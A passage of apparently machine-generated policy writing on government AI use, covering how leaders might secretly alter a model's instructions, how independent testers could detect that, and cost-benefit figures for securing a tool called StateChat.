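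A government that controls its model could alter it to please its leaders. A president who disliked gloomy reports, for example, could have the model trained to sound optimistic. State ownership makes this easier, but a government can do something similar with a rented model by adding a sentence to its standing instructions. Testers could expose such a sentence by asking the model the same questions with and without the instructions. They should work for an inspector or auditor whom the minister can't easily dismiss, and the ministry should keep a permanent record of every change. These safeguards would probably work against an overeager official, but less well against a leader willing to fire the testers, as President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

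Finally, strict protection may cost more than the tool is worth. The Technology Modernization Fund values StateChat's projected savings for 2026, nearly 2 million hours, at $94 million, or about $47 an hour. If strict protection cost $20 million a year, an invented figure, the tool would have to save about 426,000 hours to pay for it:

$20 million / $47 ≈ 426,000 hours

That is only about a fifth of the projection, so StateChat could justify the expense even if users had greatly overestimated the time they save. A ministry with 2,000 users could not, because at the same rate it would save about 65,000 hours, worth $3 million, while some of its security costs would be nearly as high as those of a large department. It might do better to share a system with other ministries or to keep its most sensitive work off AI.

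Time saved is only part of the calculation, because protection also prevents losses. Suppose a ministry could spend another $5 million a year to reduce the annual chance of a serious compromise from 5 to 2 percent. This would be worthwhile if the compromise would cost more than $167 million:

$5 million / (0.05 − 0.02) ≈ $167 million

A large trade agreement could easily involve that much money, but most disputes over fishing rights probably would not. A ministry that graded each use separately could buy the extra protection for its trade negotiators without buying it for its press office.
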